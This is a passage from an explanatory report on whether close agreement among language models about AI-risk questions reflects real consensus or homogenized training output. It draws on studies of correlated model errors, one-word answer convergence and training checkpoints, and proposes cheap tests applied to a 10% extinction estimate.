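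The majority vote scored 74.6%, beating 11 of the 15 models and the average model by almost ten points. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. On an open crux, nobody knows that, so the average model is the fairer comparison.

Unanimous answers were right even more often, at least 95% of the time, since all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on only five. Agreement was strong evidence on this test, even though the models' errors were highly correlated. However, Manrique and colleagues attribute one of the five questions that every model got wrong to contested legal doctrine and another to ambiguity, and alignment cruxes are often both contested and ambiguous.

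*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also finds that agreement between different models can be a useful sign of a correct answer. It describes a shared-error floor, the probability that all the models agree on the same wrong answer. Measuring agreement cannot reveal these errors, because they look exactly like correct unanimous answers.

### Agreement among the well informed

The models may agree because they were all trained on the arguments, which some human experts have not read. A recent model's training text very likely includes the main papers on deceptive AI and interpretability, along with many of the objections to them. Most of Field's respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term. Doctors who have all read the same clinical trial will agree about a drug more than a group in which only half have read it, and their agreement is no reason to distrust them. Human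 experts who had all read the alignment literature might agree as closely as the models do.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats narrow spread as a defect in itself. It defends the models' competence, but their answers still aren't independent, because reading the same arguments helped produce them. If the literature in the invented example were a good guide on 90% of questions instead of two-thirds, agreement among ten models would multiply the odds by 9 instead of 2. Agreement among a thousand would still multiply them by 9, because the strength of the evidence depends on how often the literature points the right way.

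There is also some evidence that people still disagree more than the models do after reading the arguments. Field found only a weak link between familiarity and views of the risks, and CaML's panel was divided on interpretability tools even though its members work on alignment or related subjects. Neither result is decisive, because even well-read people have read different things.

The literature may be slanted. People who think a risk is serious have more reason to write about it than people who dismiss it, so even a model trained on all of it may have learned from a one-sided sample. Public text also lacks AI companies' unpublished results. If either problem misleads one model, it will probably mislead the others too.

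### Human experts aren't independent either

Goldman points out that two experts in the same field who never influence each other are often both influenced by a third. Alignment researchers often share teachers, employers and forums. If the errors of CaML's respondents had a correlation of 0.2, the middle of the range Spiro cites, the 14 panellists would count as about four independent respondents and the 96 forum readers as about five. The 84% agreement among those readers about interpretability tools therefore also deserves less weight than agreement among 96 independent respondents would.

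People have some sources of independence that models in a simple poll lack. One researcher may have spent a year trying to fool an interpretability tool, and another may have watched a tool catch a problem nobody expected. These experiences give them separate evidence, as Goldman requires. A few people with such evidence could outweigh a much larger group that relies on the same papers.

Agreement between models and people isn't independent confirmation either, because models learn from what people write. Spiro compared how far the models and the Metaculus community overestimated or underestimated the likelihood of events in five subject areas. For questions resolved before ChatGPT appeared, the two patterns correlated at 0.87, which suggests the models inherited human biases. Five subject areas are too few to be sure of this, and for later questions the correlation was slightly negative.

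### Why nobody can calculate the correlation for an open crux

Calculating a model's errors requires knowing the truth. For an open crux, researchers have only the models' answers, and very different combinations of competence and dependence can produce the same answers.

How often two models agree does not by itself show whether their agreement is good evidence. Suppose they give the same answer to about 90% of a set of open yes-or-no questions. They could each be right 95% of the time with independent errors, so that both are right on 90.25% of the questions and both wrong on 0.25%. Their agreement would then be excellent evidence. Or they could each be right only half of the time, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, so that both are right on 45% of the questions and both wrong on another 45%. A shared answer would then be as likely to be wrong as right, so their agreement would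 be worthless as evidence.

Estimating how models' errors vary together takes many questions. A single question, even if its answer were known, would give only one error for each model's average answer.

Researchers can use a correlation measured on law, forecasting or Fermi questions, but they have to assume that it also holds for alignment questions. The studies above give little reason to trust any single value, since they use different measures and mostly older or smaller models. Alignment questions that experiments have since settled would be a closer match, provided the models answered them without having read the results. There may be too few such questions to estimate a correlation precisely, and the settled ones may be easier than those still open.

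## How to tell consensus from homogenized output

Consensus and homogenized output would both make models' answers to a crux close together, so we can't tell from a narrow spread which one produced it. A useful test has to measure something that would differ between the two.

Consensus and homogenized output differ in how the models would have answered if the evidence had been different. Suppose thirty models rate the interpretability statement at +2 or +3. If this is consensus, they would have given lower ratings if interpretability tools had caught every deceptive AI in experiments. If it is homogenized output, their ratings would have stayed the same. Researchers can't observe how the models would have answered, but they can change the evidence, the training data or the prompt and check which changes affect the answers.

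Both explanations can be partly true. A model may reach "probably yes" by weighing arguments and then pick +2 over +4 out of habit. Only the models' agreement on the direction, not on the number, would then be consensus.

### How similar is too similar?

Any test also needs a baseline for how similar we should expect responses to be even when respondents think for themselves. The best-known claim that models are too alike is in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot use, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They used an embedding model to turn each response into a list of numbers, then scored each pair of responses by cosine similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

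When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

Jiang and colleagues used responses to different requests as a baseline, and their similarity was only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that almost any sensible answers to the same request would score above this baseline, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They went back to responses from 43 of the original models and looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. For example, one metaphor might compare time to a river and another might compare it to a thief.

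| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (a language model labelled the ideas) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (an algorithm grouped the embeddings) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | not given | 61% |

Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas therefore pass the 0.8 threshold. Same-request pairs in general pass it two to three times as often, so some effect remains. But this only shows that many of those pairs share an idea. People's answers to the same request would sometimes share one too, and neither team measured how often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

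The dispute is narrower than it looks. Jiang and colleagues described the metaphors about time as two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found rivers in 90% of the original responses and weaving in only 3%. They therefore reject the two-cluster description but confirm that one idea dominates. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues call the pairs of responses to different requests only a reference for the similarity scale, not a matched baseline.

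The prompt also affects measured diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on 15 models and 12 topics, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The poet prompt raised one measure of how many directions the embeddings vary in from 13.8 to 44.8. The variety of ideas, as labeled by a language model, rose much less, from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas to 4.0, and chance could explain that difference.

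For free-text answers about alignment, the baseline problem is probably worse. "Interpretability tools will probably catch a deceptive AI" and "Interpretability tools will probably miss a deceptive AI" differ by one word, so their embeddings may be very similar although the answers are opposites. A researcher should therefore first classify the position each answer takes, then measure agreement. A researcher who still uses embeddings should use two baselines, the similarity between answers that take opposite positions and the similarity between answers that people demonstrably wrote themselves.

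Prompting for variety doesn't solve this either. A startling metaphor can be a good one, but a model that picks a startling answer about interpretability isn't giving the answer it finds most likely.

### Agreement where no answer is correct

One-word answers avoid the trouble with embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", and asked for a one-word answer. Each model answered each prompt eight times. Any tree is a correct answer, so the models have no evidence to weigh, yet 95% of the answers to that prompt were "oak". On 28 of the 96 prompts, one word made up at least 80% of answers. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

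A script reduced each reply to one lower-case word and merged plurals and spelling variants. Parikh then counted two answers as the same only if the words were identical. When Parikh dropped the one-word instruction, "oak" still led 95% of replies, so the instruction didn't create the agreement.

Each model also gets a surprisal score, which measures how unusual its answers are among those of all the other models:

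surprisal = −log₂((matching answers from other models + 1) / (all answers from other models + number of different answers))

Suppose the other 104 models give 832 answers to the tree prompt, of which 790 are "oak", and ten different trees appear in total. "Oak" then scores −log₂(791/842), or 0.09 bits. A tree that no other model named scores −log₂(1/842), or 9.7 bits. Without the 1 added to each tree's count, that score would be infinite. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers, and each extra bit means its answers are half as likely among the other models. Scores ran from 1.0 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.3 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

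People also converge on common answers, but less than the models do. Parikh compared 20 of the categories with an older study in which American students listed members of each category, using only each student's first answer. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For trees, the figures were 95% and 31%. Unlike the models, the students expected to give a whole list. They were also a narrow group, surveyed around 2004. A broader group would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap.

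Countries were one of the two exceptions. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived, while the models named it in two of 820 answers. People can also converge because they share circumstances, rather than because of anything about the question.

The models weren't simply choosing the most common English word. In 82 of the 96 categories, their top answer was less common in English than another answer they gave. For example, "potato" is more common than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers.

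Two further findings affect how to read a poll on alignment. Models that avoided the top answer mostly chose the same runner-up. For example, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiment answers that weren't "ketchup". If ten of thirty models dissented on a crux and all gave the same alternative, their dissent might be a shared habit too. Reasoning also made answers more conventional. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, average surprisal was 2.1 bits without it and 1.5 bits with it. Reasoning can evidently make models' answers more alike even on questions that don't call for it.

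### Where in training the agreement appears

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example requests paired with good answers. Preference training such as DPO often follows, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. A few developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage. Parikh gave the 96 prompts to three of these series of checkpoints and measured how often each checkpoint gave the most common answer among the 105 models.

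| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning produces the largest jump in every row. Part of that jump comes from learning to answer at all, since a base model only continues text. To exclude this effect, Parikh measured the probability each model assigned to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the top answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning didn't raise that share for the larger OLMo model, but it put more probability on the top answer. Fine-tuning seems to have mostly strengthened a preference the model had already learned from text.

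Fortier, Chen and West (2026) reached a similar conclusion experimentally in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on topics other than the ones they tested. For most of the test topics, the model then produced certain metaphors clearly more often than others, such as time as a river, although none of these had appeared in the examples.

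They also added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the added metaphor was already the model's favourite, it rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When the metaphor compared time to a sandwich or doubt to old sushi, the model never picked it up from a single example, though five to seven copies were enough for it to pick up an odd metaphor about time.

A model can keep giving the same answer while other models settle on a different one. When Fortier and colleagues prompted base models to answer like a cheerful assistant, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 called it a thief in 85% and 76%. But all three most often compared doubt to a shadow.

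Some shared answers emerge after pretraining. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never picked the word "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, it picked "serendipity" 14% of the time, more often than any other word. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, and some of those 395 contained the output of a made-up random-word tool. This is only a correlation, but it suggests how a small quirk in the training data might become a common answer.

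### What the habit implies for a crux

Before seeing the census, someone might have argued that models would scatter if the evidence didn't favour any answer, so that close agreement must reflect evidence. "Oak" is a counterexample. Suppose models cluster 90% of the time when the evidence favours one answer. If they clustered only 10% of the time when it didn't, agreement would multiply the odds that the evidence favours an answer by 9. If they cluster 60% of the time anyway, it multiplies those odds by only 1.5. (These figures are invented, because nobody has counted how often models cluster on balanced cruxes.)

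Models' habit of giving the same answers makes their agreement weaker evidence, but it can still be evidence. Models tend to name the same tree, but that is no reason to doubt them when they agree that two plus two is four. A crux also differs from a prompt like "Name a tree" because it gives a model arguments to weigh. The habit isn't universal, since the most common answer when models named a virtue, honesty, made up only 23% of responses. On the Colombian-law questions, unanimous answers were nearly always right even though the models' errors were correlated.

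Legal "reasonableness" lies somewhere between trees and cruxes, because it calls for judgement but has no uniquely correct number. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people 25 such questions, for example how many weeks late a building project can reasonably be. About half of the people gave the ideal amount instead. The models' answers were more uniform than people's, but usually fell within the range that people gave. This agreement isn't arbitrary, but it leaves out much of the human disagreement. The prompt told the models not to reason, so their answers may have been closer to first impressions than is desirable in a poll on alignment.

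### Tests that could separate the two

The table lists six tests and the closest evidence so far from the studies discussed here.

| Test | Consensus predicts | Homogenized output predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cruxes that no published poll covers | Models agree where the evidence is one-sided and split where it is balanced | Models agree equally closely on both, or scatter without a number to copy | Kauk's question came from a published poll |
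| Models trained without the published estimates | Answers barely change | Answers shift or scatter | Kauk suggests it for future work |
| Base models compared with later checkpoints | Different base models already favour the same answer | Post-training brings different answers together | Run on metaphors and one-word answers, not on opinions |
| Reasons | Models give different reasons, and removing a reason changes the answer | Models repeat one reason, or removing it changes nothing | Kauk collected explanations but removed no reasons |
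| A new argument or an irrelevant cue | Good arguments move answers and cues don't | Cues move answers as much as arguments do, or nothing moves them | Wording and option-order studies cover cues |
| Matched questions with known answers | Models are usually right when they agree this closely | Models agree as closely when they are wrong | Run on law questions, not on settled alignment questions |

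#### Removing what models could copy

A new crux works best if the researcher controls the evidence. A prompt could describe a fictional interpretability tool and its results in twenty trials with deceptive AIs. The tool could catch 19 of the 20 in one version, 10 in another, and 2 in a third. If models weigh evidence, their ratings should change with the results, and the models should disagree most in the middle version. If they give +2 or +3 in all three, they are giving a default rating regardless of the evidence. However, a model might respond to simple, made-up results and still give its default rating when the real evidence is long and messy.

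Withholding published estimates from training is harder, because articles and forum posts repeat the same numbers. It also requires training new models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, show one way to vary training data with little compute. They split a fixed body of text into as many as 16 separate parts and trained an identical copy of a small model on each. They measured how well the models predicted text, not the opinions the models expressed, but researchers could use the same design to include the published estimates in some copies' training data and exclude them from others'.

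#### Comparing checkpoints

Suppose the base versions of several models tend to give different answers to a crux, and their answers converge after post-training. Most fine-tuning examples contain little new evidence about alignment, so the convergence would be some evidence of homogenized output. It wouldn't be conclusive, because fine-tuning may also teach a model to use arguments it already had.

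If the base models agree from the start, the cause is probably the text they share. That text contains both the arguments and other people's conclusions, so the agreement could reflect either. Spreads are also hard to compare across training stages. A base model continues text as many different authors might, so its answers should vary widely even if the evidence clearly favours one side.

#### Reasons, arguments and cues

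Different reasons for the same answer are mild evidence of consensus, because a single copied phrase is less likely to produce them. Identical reasons could come from copying or from one argument being decisive. Asking a model to rate again without one of its reasons is more informative. For example, if its reason for thinking deceptive AIs can hide is that they can encode a behaviour in several places at once, the researcher can ask it to assume that they can't encode it that way. If the rating stays the same, either the model has other reasons or the rating didn't depend on that one.

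Testing a new argument requires a control, because models may change their answers in response to any confident paragraph. The researcher can write a sound argument and an unsound one of the same length and tone, and give each to a separate set of runs. Other runs get an irrelevant change, such as a participant number that happens to be 70 or a rewording of the question that keeps its meaning. If the models' agreement is consensus, only the sound argument should have much effect. If no prompt has any effect, the result is ambiguous, because the model may already have taken the argument into account.

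#### Questions with known answers

The best matches would again be alignment questions that experiments settled after the models' training data ended. A researcher could select the questions where the models' answers agree as closely as they do on the crux, then count how often those answers were right.

The census suggests adding statements that have no right answer, such as one about a tool that doesn't exist. If models also rate those +2 or +3, their agreement on the real statement is little evidence of consensus.

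### The tests applied to the 10% estimate

The probability of extinction or disempowerment is a natural first case because Kauk has already found close agreement on it. Existing evidence rules out the simplest kind of copying. The 2023 survey's median for this exact question was 5%, and AI Impacts didn't publish the later figure of 10% until September 2026. Yet older models' estimates weren't clearly lower than newer ones'. Less direct copying is still possible, because 10% was the 2023 median for the question about losing control of AI and is also a convenient round number.

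To check whether models answer 10% out of habit, a researcher could give the same models the same prompt about an asteroid causing human extinction this century, which is certainly far less likely than 10%. If the models still answered 10%, that would be strong evidence of homogenized output. A much lower answer would rule out a habit of answering 10% whatever the risk, but it would be compatible with both consensus and homogenized output, because the models could have copied a different number for asteroids.

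Fine-tuning could test how much expert polls influence a model's estimates. Three copies of an open model would train on the same arguments about AI risk, but with made-up expert medians of 2%, 10% and 40%. If each copy then gave roughly the median it was trained on, the number would come from the polls. If all three stayed near 10%, the polls would be an unlikely source, provided the training had worked. Fortier and colleagues' food metaphors show that a model can ignore a single surprising example, so the made-up medians would have to appear many times. Answers of 7%, 10% and 15% would be ambiguous, because a careful person would also give some weight to what experts think.

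Kauk's question about causes allows a test of reasons. Most answers named loss of control as the most likely of four primary causes. The most likely of four causes must account for at least a quarter of the risk. A model that puts the total at 10% should therefore give 7.7% or less when told to assume that people will always keep control of AI:

0.075 / (1 − 0.025) = 0.077

If the answer stayed at 10%, that would mean the number didn't depend on the stated cause. A lower answer would show that the model's answers are consistent, but a model can also consistently adjust a number it copied.

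The effects of arguments and cues are easiest to compare in log-odds. Suppose the average estimate rises from 10% to 20% (an increase of 0.81 in log-odds) after a sound argument that the risk is higher, and to 19% (0.75) after an unsound one. The quality of the argument made almost no difference, which would be evidence of homogenized output. If the unsound argument had raised the estimate only to 11% (0.11), the result would favour consensus. The evidence for consensus would be stronger if a sound argument that the risk is lower also reduced the estimate.

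Questions with known answers help least here, because no similar catastrophe has happened to check the 10% estimate against. Researchers could score the models on shorter-term forecasts about AI, such as whether a certain kind of incident will happen within a year. Poor forecasts would weaken the case for trusting the 10%, but good ones would strengthen it only a little, because skill at predicting next year's incidents may not carry over to predicting extinction.

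Most of this is cheap. The asteroid question, the assumption about control, the two arguments for higher risk and the irrelevant cue make five prompts. Running each prompt five times on all 241 models at one reasoning setting would take 6,025 calls and cost about $63 at Kauk's prices. The fine-tuning experiment would cost more and would need models with public weights, so its result might not hold for the most capable closed models.
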